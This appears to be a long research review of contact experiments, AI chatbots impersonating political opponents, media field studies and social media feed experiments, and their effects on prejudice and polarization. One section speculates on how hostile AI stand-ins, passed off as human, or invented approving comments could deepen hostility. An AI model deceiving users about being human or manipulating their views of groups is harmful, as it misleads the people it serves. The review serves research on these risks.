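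The conversations reduced support for anti-democratic practices but not for political violence. About a fifth of people wanted more than 104 reais to have a conversation, so they never had one, and the experiment can't show how it would have affected them.

This effect is several times larger than Lowe's average. Before the call, people had badly underestimated how respectful their partners would be, and the effect may be larger partly because the conversation corrected that mistake. A system that keeps opponents apart would leave the mistake in place, and it would meet little resistance, because the most mistaken people already prefer to avoid their opponents.

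### When contact goes badly

The experiments described so far arranged for contact to go well, or at least did nothing to make it go badly. In *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) combined 936 measurements from 238 samples totaling 152,985 people. Good contact went with lower prejudice and bad contact with higher prejudice, and the link was stronger for bad contact. This difference in strength was especially large where people were free to avoid the other group and had a motive to do so.

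These are associations, and prejudice may itself cause bad encounters or make neutral ones seem bad. Most people also have more good encounters than bad ones, which could offset the difference in strength.

Paolini and colleagues suggest that people seek more contact after a good encounter, which makes their impression more detailed and more moderate, but stay away after a bad one, so nothing corrects their impression. This explanation doesn't require people to give bad experiences extra weight.

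People who avoid a group after a bad encounter can form a distorted impression of it, even if they remember every encounter perfectly. Suppose one encounter in five goes badly, and everyone stops meeting the group after their first bad one. One person in five stops after a single meeting, so all of their experience is bad. Someone who has four good encounters before a bad one has a 20% bad record, which matches the true rate. Averaged across people, the share of bad encounters is about 40%, twice the true rate.

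If a recommender stopped showing someone posts from a group after she reacted badly to one of them, she would end up with the same unrepresentative record without deciding to avoid anyone.

### Contact through a screen

Contact between groups can be indirect. In imagined contact, people picture a pleasant conversation with a member of another group. In electronic contact, they talk online. Other indirect forms include watching someone else's encounter, such as a television character's. *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which live text or voice chats had larger effects than other indirect forms, while taking on the body of someone from another group in virtual reality had no significant effect.

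Seven of Lowe's 41 experiments took place online, nearly all with political opponents. Their effects were about 0.25 SD larger than those of in-person contact. In a typical experiment, Americans either chatted by text with an opponent about the 2020 election or wrote an essay about it alone. Three days later, the chatters were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party than the essay writers. Combs, Tierney and colleagues also found that anonymous chats between opponents about a contentious policy substantially reduced polarization, in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*.

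Lowe gives three possible reasons for the larger effects of online contact. Talking online may make people less anxious, participants may pay closer attention, or they may find it easier to guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The third would make online contact look more effective than it is, and it applies equally to experiments with chatbots.

The subject of the conversation can matter too. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. When the partners described their perfect day, affective polarization fell enough to reverse two decades of increase, though the effect had faded three months later. Conversations about why they liked their own party or disliked the other one had no effect. The Brazilians also talked about politics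 and did warm to each other, but nobody had asked them to defend their side, and they had already read about their partner's hopes and worries.

### Chatbots that play a political opponent

An AI stand-in removes the need to find a willing partner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the other party but did not script its positions.

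The first study, with 608 people, measured how strongly people wanted to avoid talking about immigration with an opponent. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation and some number of minutes thinking about their own death. The researchers adjusted the number until people were indifferent between the two, and everyone had to do whatever they chose last. Talking with a real opponent was as unappealing as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.1 minutes for an AI opponent.

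In the second study, 500 people estimated how the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, then spent ten minutes asking the chatbot about environmental policy. Democrats' estimates were far off at first. They thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican mildly supported them. After the conversation, participants' estimates were 0.46 SD more accurate, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer. Those whose estimates improved most also warmed most. But this study had no control group, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

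The third and fifth studies, which included only Democrats, did have control groups. Some participants talked with a chatbot playing a Republican, and others debated a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better. The third study also had a group that played the video game Space Invaders.

| | Third study | Fifth study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 679 | 1,104 |
| Length of conversation | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
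| Extra warmth towards Republicans straight afterwards, compared with the pet debate | 12.2 points (0.58 SD) | 9.8 points (0.46 SD) |
| Effect a week later | 0.15 SD | 0.05 SD, not significant |

The Space Invaders group felt no warmer than the people who debated pets, so the effect doesn't come from chatting with an AI as such. Most of the effect was gone within a week. Across the two follow-ups combined, about 0.12 SD remained, mainly among the more extreme half of partisans. In the fifth study, 21% of the effect remained according to a rank-based analysis, which better suits data with many ratings near zero.

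If that rate of fading is typical, the effects of weekly conversations would not build up much. If every conversation added as much warmth as the first (0.39 SD, using the rank-based effect), warmth would peak at about 0.49 SD above normal after each one and drop to 0.10 SD before the next. But Lira Luttges and colleagues did not test repeated conversations.

In the fourth study, which looked at behaviour, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes either talking with an AI opponent or in a debate about pets. They then chose between three minutes with a real opponent and three minutes reflecting on death. Of those who had talked with the AI opponent, 67% chose the real one, compared with 61% of the others. The difference is modest, but the choice had consequences, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers. The result also suggests that a simulated encounter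 can lead to a real one, and real encounters in Brazil had effects that lasted for months.

### Separating party from opinion

A Republican who talks with a Democrat usually disagrees with her as well, so ordinary conversations can't separate the effect of party from the effect of opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to vary the two separately. Each of their 1,983 participants chose a political issue and wrote a position on it. They then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

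The table compares three of the groups with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in the gap in warmth between the parties | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | 4.3 points more warmth towards the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | 2.3 points less warmth towards their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | 2.3 points more warmth towards the other party |

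The effect of a disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect the effect came partly from their instruction to stay civil. The comparison group talked with an agreeable ally, so if that makes people more partisan, some of each effect is just the absence of that increase.

Participants' own positions on the issue did not become more or less extreme, but their beliefs about the other party changed. After exchanging a few messages with a chatbot playing an opponent who agreed with them, they placed the other party as a whole 11 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale. Yet the researchers had assigned the chatbot's position to fit the experiment, whether or not many members of that party held it.

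At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered again, and almost all the differences had disappeared. The exception was for people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them. They had initially placed their party 5.4 points further from themselves than the comparison group did, and 3.9 points of that gap remained.

Users might not choose such conversations. Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, so a company that wants to increase engagement would have a reason to offer that one.

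### AI deep canvassing

Kalla and Broockman tested deep canvassing, in which canvassers and voters trade personal stories. The method takes a lot of work for an effect of at most 0.08 SD. According to *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), their experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model as the canvasser. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about either immigration or smartphones, in conversations with the same structure. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 SD and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14 SD. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 100-point scale. If the scale's SD is about 25 points,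 that is 0.1 SD, which would mean little of the effect had faded.

The AI opponents in the studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues had about four times the immediate effect, but most of it disappeared within a week. The outcomes differ, and warmth towards a party may change more easily and revert sooner than prejudice against immigrants. Still, ranking the two by their immediate effects would mislead readers about which matters more a month later.

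The effects of AI conversations about prejudice don't always last so well. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for transgender rights in terms that matched each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, but the gains had shrunk substantially a week later. The control group had no conversation, and 12% of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The researchers adjusted for the difference in dropout and got similar results.

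### How much is experience and how much is information

Someone who talks with a chatbot playing a Republican has an encounter and also learns what Republicans think. If the information alone produces the effect, a pamphlet might work as well, and synthetic contact would be closer to argument than to experience.

Lira Luttges and colleagues favour information as the explanation for the warming. In the second study, people who found their AI opponent more informative warmed more. How empathetic they found it did not significantly predict warming, though the two predictors did not differ reliably. The researchers also had a language model score all 4,012 conversations. On a five-point scale for content that contradicts stereotypes of the other party, conversations with AI opponents averaged 2.8 and the pet debates 1.3. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent.

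That last comparison is weak evidence, because a debate about cats and dogs will contain hardly any information about Republicans, whatever makes people warm to them. A better test would have given another group the true survey averages in a sentence or two, but none of the five studies did this.

The information was also partly inaccurate. When asked the six questions, both chatbots gave answers about 0.6 SD more extreme than those of the real partisans they stood for. The researchers argue that a chatbot only has to be less wrong than the person learning from it. That argument works for Democrats, whose estimates of Republicans were off by 1.5 SD. It works less well for Republicans, whose average estimate of Democrats was off by only 0.24 SD, less than the chatbot's error. Republicans' estimates still improved a little, perhaps because many individuals had made larger errors in opposite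 directions.

Other experiments separate the two ingredients more cleanly. In Brazil, some people watched a three-minute video in which earlier participants described their conversations and a narrator corrected common mistakes about the other side. At first, the video reduced hostility about as much as a real conversation did, including among people who had turned down 104 reais to have one. However, the testimonials contained stories as well as information.

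Hata and colleagues showed Japanese students the views of Chinese students at their university. In one group, a chatbot built from transcripts of the Chinese students' discussions presented those views and answered questions. The other group read the transcripts. Attitudes improved in both groups, and the change did not differ significantly between them. The chatbot group did somewhat better on anxiety and on seeing the other side's perspective, but the study was too imprecise to rule out chance.

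Some evidence favours experience over argument. In Santoro and Broockman's experiment, everyone talked with a political opponent about a perfect day, but only some knew that their partner was an opponent. Those who knew became less polarized than those who didn't. The conversations contained almost no political information, so the effect must come from having a pleasant conversation and knowing whom it was with. In the deep canvassing trial by Costello and colleagues, the best predictor of change was a sequence in which the AI asked about the person's own experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told an immigrant's story. Exchanges of pure information did not predict change. But participants helped steer their conversations, so the more open-minded ones may simply have been more likely to go through the sequence that ended in a story.

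Which part of contact matters probably depends on whether the problem is a mistaken belief or dislike. People who are mistaken about their opponents' views can learn the truth from a chatbot, a video or a transcript. People who dislike immigrants despite knowing what immigrants' advocates think seem to respond more to stories. In both cases the effect comes through a person, or something that resembles one, and the listener can't easily check how typical that person is.

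### Unpleasant stand-ins

Everyone who designed these chatbots wanted to reduce hostility, but someone could use the same methods with different instructions to increase it. A stand-in for the other party could be rude, evasive or fanatical. It could express views that few real members hold, or give offensive reasons for common ones. A feed could have a similar effect by showing the most unpleasant real members of a group.

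Kim and colleagues showed that a civil chatbot can make people feel colder towards their own party just by disagreeing with them. The only effect that lasted a month was this sense of distance from the party. A designer who wanted to weaken a party could invent AI members who disappoint its supporters. In studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, chatbots exaggerated partisan positions without being told to, so a company could also mislead well-informed users by accident.

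A hostile stand-in would also have an advantage over a chatbot that argues, since an argument stops working when the listener leaves. If Paolini and colleagues are right, the stand-in's designer would need only a few minutes of her attention, because a bad encounter can do more harm once she leaves and avoids the people who might have corrected her impression.

It may not be that easy. In Brazil, talking with the more hostile partners made people less hostile, although those partners were real people who mostly behaved respectfully once the call began. Users might also blame the chatbot instead of the group it stands in for. And if the effect of an unpleasant conversation fades as fast as that of a pleasant one, the designer would have to keep arranging more of them with people who have good reason to stop.

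No published experiment seems to have tested a chatbot built to make another group look bad. The closest experiments varied how considerate an opposing chatbot was. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans talk with a chatbot that either opposed their most polarized political view or discussed something non-political. One version of the opposing chatbot was firm and direct, while others acknowledged the person's views, and some of these also asked questions. Arguing with an opposing chatbot made people's views less extreme. The considerate versions did more than the blunt one to improve people's feelings towards human opponents and their willingness to talk with them. So a chatbot's manners can affect how people feel about other humans, though even the blunt version was far from abusive.

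The chatbot in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) opened with a provocative remark and, in one version, kept trying to win the argument. It finished by commenting on the merits of what the participant had said, a step that a hostile designer would leave out.

Evidence from real contact is more relevant. Lowe cites a 2014 experiment by the political scientist Ryan Enos as one of the known cases in which contact under poor conditions did harm. Enos sent Spanish speakers to wait on the platforms of commuter stations around Boston, and regular passengers became more opposed to immigration. The Spanish speakers' presence was enough to cause this, as they did nothing unpleasant and didn't argue for anything. The passengers had no way of knowing that a researcher had sent the Spanish speakers there.

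Participants in most of the chatbot experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but a hostile designer would probably pass the stand-in off as human. Testing that directly would mean deceiving people to make them more prejudiced, which an ethics board would be unlikely to approve. Researchers could run a milder version with invented groups, since nobody has prior feelings about them. They could randomly assign people to a pleasant or an unpleasant stand-in, let them choose whether to meet more members of its group, and measure their opinion of the group a month later.

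## Field studies of television, radio, news diets and lived events

The chatbot conversations in most contact experiments lasted ten minutes or less, and the stories used in laboratory studies are about as short. People can follow a soap opera or a news channel for years. Field studies of these longer exposures didn't involve AI, but they give the best available evidence on what happens outside a laboratory when the stories, news or events people experience change.

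### Dramas with a social message

In 2004 the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija began broadcasting a radio soap opera in Rwanda, where radio had helped to incite the genocide ten years earlier. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") was about two fictional communities that slide into violence. They represented Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers couldn't mention because of censorship.

For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) recruited 40 adults in each of 12 communities. She paired similar communities and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear the drama and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group and sat with the listeners without steering their discussion.

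The scriptwriters had some characters explain things, such as how violence builds gradually and how people recover from trauma. Other characters set an example, like the two lovers from opposite communities who start a youth coalition for peace. Paluck tested the effect of the explanations with questions about beliefs, and the effect of the examples with questions about norms, meaning what people do or should do.

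The explanations had little effect. The drama did not detectably shift listeners' answers in the intended direction on seven questions about violence, prejudice and trauma, and listeners became less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover.

The examples had more effect. For someone with a 50% chance of telling her children to marry within their own group, a year of the drama would have lowered that chance to roughly 40%. Listeners also became more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree. At the end, Paluck gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share, and researchers quietly recorded the discussion. Typically someone proposed entrusting the stereo to the local authorities. The six groups that had heard the drama raised seven dissenting proposals in total, compared with one from the six that had heard the health programme.

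Within this single programme, showing people how to behave worked better than telling them what to believe, but the comparison isn't clean because the two methods dealt with different subjects. The explanations also conflicted with what many participants remembered. Sixty-nine percent had lost at least one relative in 1994, and many rejected the message that violence builds up slowly. One recalled that it "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

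Paluck measured the changes at the end of the year, so the experiment doesn't show how long they lasted. It also can't separate the effect of the drama from the effect of hearing it in company, because people who listen together learn what the characters do and also see how their neighbours react.

Commercial soap operas can have unplanned effects. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied Brazil's largest network, Globo, in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). In Globo's soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one, while real Brazilian families were much larger. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years. After it reached an area, women's annual chance of giving birth fell by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5%, and the effect was larger among poorer women.

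Globo didn't choose its areas at random, so births might have fallen because richer or faster-changing places received the signal earlier. This explanation is less likely because births didn't fall in the same way when a rival network that showed mainly imported programmes arrived, and because parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after its characters. The drop in births is also a change in behaviour, and the study didn't measure the beliefs behind it.

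*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019), by Abhijit Banerjee, La Ferrara and Victor Orozco, reports a randomized trial in Nigeria that did measure beliefs. The researchers showed about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25 in 80 communities either *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV, or an unrelated drama. Eight months later, the *Shuga* audience knew more about HIV and had changed their attitudes to risky sex. They were twice as likely to get tested, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. Effects were larger among people who said they were more involved in the story, which is consistent with laboratory work on absorption. The researchers also showed some groups material about what other young people thought, to shift perceived norms, but it made no significant difference.

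### Characters as a form of contact

Regular viewers often feel that they know a character or presenter who has no idea they exist. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this parasocial interaction. In 2005 Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes combined the idea with Allport's work on contact. Their parasocial contact hypothesis holds that getting to know likeable minority characters on screen can reduce prejudice much as meeting people in person can.

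A survey of 245 students found that those who watched more *Will & Grace*, an American comedy with two gay leading characters, were less prejudiced against gay people, especially if they knew few gay people. But prejudiced students may simply have avoided the programme.

A 2020 meta-analysis by John Banas and colleagues covered 79 cases of contact through media. Positive portrayals were associated with less prejudice (r = −0.23) and negative portrayals with more (r = 0.31). If these correlations are causal, they amount to effects of about 0.5 and 0.65 standard deviations. Negative portrayals had the stronger link to prejudice, and Paolini and colleagues found the same for negative face-to-face contact. The meta-analysis found no detectable difference between getting to know a minority character and watching a character from the viewer's own group get on with one.

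The characters in the Rwandan drama stood for real groups, and its listeners reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders (3.52 against 3.41 on a four-point scale). This result fits Schiappa and colleagues' hypothesis, although Paluck didn't set out to test it and group discussion may have contributed.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

News channels are a closer parallel to a feed than dramas are, because they mostly select real events rather than invent them. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested what happens when regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, watch its more liberal competitor CNN.

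The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. All 763 participants had said beforehand that they would be willing to watch CNN for pay. For four weeks in September 2020, 304 of them received $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings, and the rest carried on as usual. To earn the money, the paid viewers had to answer questions about the programmes, and they got 12.4 out of 15 right on average, according to Picot's interview with the researchers, *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that they watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, which comes to about 23 hours and $350 each over the four weeks.

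Three days after the payments stopped, the paid group differed from the control group on many questions. They were more supportive of voting by mail, and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots or that more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* gives differences of 6 or 7 points on three questions.

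Broader political attitudes changed less. Ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, and there was no detectable effect on voting. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

For comparison, six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Per hour of attention, the chatbot's argument had a far larger effect, even allowing for differences in timing and scales. But this comparison doesn't account for how much time people already choose to spend watching television. Before the television experiment, the Fox viewers were watching about 14 hours of the channel a week without being paid.

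Two months after people were free to choose what to watch again, most had gone back to their old viewing habits and opinions, according to Lempinen, though Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive.

### Slanting a story and leaving it out

A news channel can favour one side by how it covers a story or by whether it covers the story at all. In September 2020, CNN and Fox both covered voting by mail, CNN sympathetically and Fox with warnings about fraud. Viewers of either channel could notice the tone and take it into account.

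Omission is harder for viewers to correct for. Transcript counts quoted by Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, show that CNN broadcast 21,244 words on Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, while Fox broadcast 2,086. On the severity of the disease, CNN broadcast 10,251 words and Fox 709. A Fox viewer may know that the channel favours Trump, but she still can't tell which failures she has missed or how serious they were. CNN also left things out, giving much less coverage than Fox to Trump's part in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

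Broockman and Kalla call this practice partisan coverage filtering. They worry most about accountability, since voters can't punish a politician for a mistake they have never heard of.

The experiment suggests that the missing stories mattered, because people learned facts that CNN had covered and Fox hadn't. But it doesn't isolate their effect, because switching channels also changed the tone and the commentators' arguments and cut the time people spent watching Fox. A sharper test would have people keep watching Fox and add only the missing stories, told as neutrally as possible.

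Watching CNN made some people notice that Fox filters its coverage. The group paid to watch CNN agreed less, by 0.20 SD, that if Trump did something bad, Fox would discuss it. But their opinion of CNN didn't improve, and most went back to Fox.

### Uncensored news in Beijing

Government censorship is omission on a much larger scale. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) first surveyed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside those who already used software to bypass China's internet controls and randomly offered two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to such software.

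Few students used the software to read the news. Only 53% of those offered the software on its own activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. By contrast, 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Of the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students for four months. Newsletters describing foreign news sites had little effect. The researchers then offered $2.50 for each correct answer to four quizzes, with the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Students began to read the site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the next 14 months, those who had activated the software spent 4.4 minutes a week more on it than similar students without encouragement. (Lantern, summarising the published article,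 gives 3.4 minutes for foreign news sites as a whole.)

The table shows how encouraged students with access differed after 18 months from students without the encouragement or without access.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to seven questions about recent censored events | 0.9 more |
| Correct answers about events that Chinese media had covered | None detected |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.6 points lower |
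| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Share planning to apply to graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points higher |

Across all outcomes, the median encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile of participants to the 55th, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Students who received the encouragement but no software didn't change, so the researchers' apparent endorsement of foreign news can't explain the result.

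The new information didn't make every belief more accurate. Encouraged students expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points lower than the others did. The index ended at 3,307, so their forecast was less accurate than the others'.

Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain why so few sought out foreign news. Chen and Yang think that students underestimated how much they were missing. Those who read the *Times* came to rate foreign news as more informative and were willing to pay about a third more for access. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students bought a new one. About 21% of the students given access alone did too, probably for search engines, social media and entertainment, so the purchases are limited evidence of demand for foreign news.

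Information spread slowly between students. If one student learned of a censored event from foreign news, the chance that a roommate without access would know about it rose by 12.7 percentage points on average. In Chen and Yang's simulations, most students remained uninformed when the software was distributed more widely, but almost all became informed when everyone was also encouraged to read foreign news.

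### Living through a crash

Some experiences last longer than any subscription. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, in *Depression Babies* (2011), used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether the stock returns of a person's lifetime predict how much financial risk she takes. They averaged the returns since her birth, giving each year a weight:

weight on the return *k* years ago ∝ (age − *k*)^λ

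Every year counts equally if λ is zero, and recent years count for more if it is positive. Values between 1 and 2 fit the data best, so old experiences count for less as decades pass but still have some effect.

The formula implies that one bad year affects young people most. With λ = 1, last year's return makes up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's lifetime average and 3.3% of a 60-year-old's. A year in which shares fell by 40% instead of rising by 8% would lower the 30-year-old's average by 3.2 percentage points and the 60-year-old's by 1.6.

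People with better lifetime returns were more willing to take financial risks, more likely to own shares and more optimistic about future returns. Those at the 90th percentile of lifetime returns were about 10 percentage points more likely to own shares than those at the 10th.

Older people differ from younger ones in many ways, so Malmendier and Nagel relied on a pattern in share ownership that reversed over time. In the early 1980s, young adults had known mainly the poor returns of the 1970s, and they owned fewer shares, relative to older people, than their age would predict. After the boom of the 1990s, young adults had the better lifetime returns, and they owned more shares, relative to older people, than their age would predict. Neither a fixed effect of age nor an event that affected everyone equally in a given year could produce this reversal.

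The study still doesn't fully settle the cause. Researchers can't randomly assign birth years, and generations with different lifetime returns also differ in schooling, experience of unemployment and war, and the investments available when they started to save. People who lived through booms may also be richer in ways that surveys miss, and richer people can afford more risk. Even if lifetime returns are the cause, the study can't separate the effect of living through an event from that of hearing others explain it, because most people who didn't own shares learned of crashes from newspapers and relatives.

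The same difficulty affects research on politics. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that after reunification, East Germans favored a larger role for the state than West Germans did, and estimated that the gap would take one or two generations to close. Either living under communism or being taught its ideas for decades might explain the gap.

Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo came closer to an experiment on lived events in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they randomly gave some voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process, and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Having a stake in the market shifted their votes even though the researchers supplied no political messages, but participants may have read more news and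 arguments because they had money at risk.

### Which patterns would carry over to AI

Hours of exposure don't explain the differences between these studies. The Rwandan groups heard about 16 hours of drama, and the Fox viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN. The encouraged Beijing students spent around five hours in total on the *Times* site, yet their trust in the government fell by the equivalent of 16 points on a 100-point scale.

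Continued exposure may matter more. The students were still reading foreign news shortly before the final survey, while the Fox viewers had mostly stopped watching CNN two months before theirs. The Beijing experiment therefore shows only that an effect can last as long as people keep reading. *Shuga* is an exception, since some of its effects were present eight months after a short series.

There is better evidence that effects are larger when people have few other sources. In Beijing, knowledge rose most among students from rural areas and poor families, and among those who hadn't travelled abroad. Effects were also larger among poorer women in Brazil and *Will & Grace* viewers with few gay acquaintances. Chen and Yang compare persuasion rates, the share of people who adopt a view they didn't hold before because of what they read or saw. Their median estimate is 45%, compared with 3–8% in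 an earlier study of Fox News in the United States, where viewers had many alternatives. The studies measured different outcomes, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who start out knowing less also have more to learn, which may explain some of the larger effects.

If the pattern holds, an AI system would have the most influence over someone who learns nearly everything about a subject from it. Many television viewers are already in a similar position. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, estimate that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that few viewers loyal to one side also watch the other.

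People often decline new sources, as the students did with foreign news and the Fox viewers did with CNN once the payments stopped. Brazilians, however, watched soap operas without being paid. Broockman and Kalla argue that people get into the habit of watching partisan channels for their non-political attractions, and so keep watching even when they don't fully share a channel's slant. This suggests that few people would use an AI system that offered balanced news as a separate option, but a system that changed the mix of content in a service people already enjoy wouldn't need them to opt in. Experiments that change social media feeds test this more directly.

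The evidence that norms change before beliefs comes mainly from Rwanda, and it is mixed. Several of Paluck's norm questions were about what people should do, which is close to measuring an attitude. Answers to the question most directly about other people, whether there was mistrust in the community, did not detectably change. She measured norms, beliefs and behaviour at the same time, so she couldn't tell which changed first. In Nigeria, knowledge and attitudes changed, but the added material about norms made no difference. Watching CNN changed beliefs about facts within a month.

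Whether people could check a claim against their own experience may better explain the difference. Rwandans had seen how the violence began, but Fox viewers had no first-hand knowledge of infection rates abroad, and the students couldn't observe events that their media had concealed. If so, curation would most strongly affect beliefs about distant places, national trends and strangers, which are also the subjects people rely on screens for most.

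Changing norms may be harder for a personalised system than for a broadcast. Rwandan listeners heard the same episodes as their neighbours and could see how their neighbours reacted, and Brazilian viewers knew that much of the country was watching the same soap opera. Someone alone with a feed of stories that nobody else sees can learn what the characters do, but not whether her neighbours approve. A system could try to make up for this by showing her comments and approval from people it had selected or invented.

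## Field experiments on social media feeds

Experiments on real feeds resemble AI curation more than television studies do, because they change which posts people see on a service they already use. Researchers have done this in three ways.

- The platform can alter the feed itself. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did this with a group of academics in 2020. A platform can provide very large samples, but the academics depend on its cooperation.
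- Users can change their own settings. X, formerly Twitter, offers a "For you" feed, in which an algorithm adds, hides and reorders posts, and a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid people to stay on one or the other. They didn't need X's permission, but they could compare only the feeds that X offers.
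- A browser extension can alter posts on their way to the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe one that intercepts the posts X sends, passes them to a server for scoring and displays them in a new order about three seconds later. Researchers can test rankings of their own design this way, but only on people using a desktop browser.

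Reordering posts changes which ones people pay attention to. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of a popular Reddit feed, with the same ten posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by about 40%, though participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. If live feeds work the same way, reranking affects people mainly through what they notice, and doesn't make the top posts seem more credible.

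### The earlier record and the Meta studies

Early field experiments added sources that people hadn't chosen. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018) paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter bot that shared messages from the other side. The Republicans became more conservative, while the Democrats didn't change significantly. Ro'ee Levy (2021) found that asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side slightly reduced polarization. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put Levy's effect at 0.03 SD, or about one point on the feeling thermometer. Both results could be right, since Bail measured policy views and Levy found his effect in feelings about the parties.

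The experiments that Meta and academics ran during the 2020 US election were much larger, and sceptics often cite them as evidence that feeds have little political influence. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The researchers expected this to reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

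Users spent much less time on both platforms, and the content they saw changed considerably. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that the chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content, more posts from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

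Another experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether Facebook users hear mostly from people who agree with them and whether this polarizes them. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources.

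For three months, Facebook pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of the experiment's 23,377 participants, which cut those sources from 53.7% to 36.2% of what that group saw. Sources with no clear leaning replaced more of that content than opposing sources did. None of the eight main measures of attitudes and beliefs changed significantly, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. For affective polarization, the sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD.

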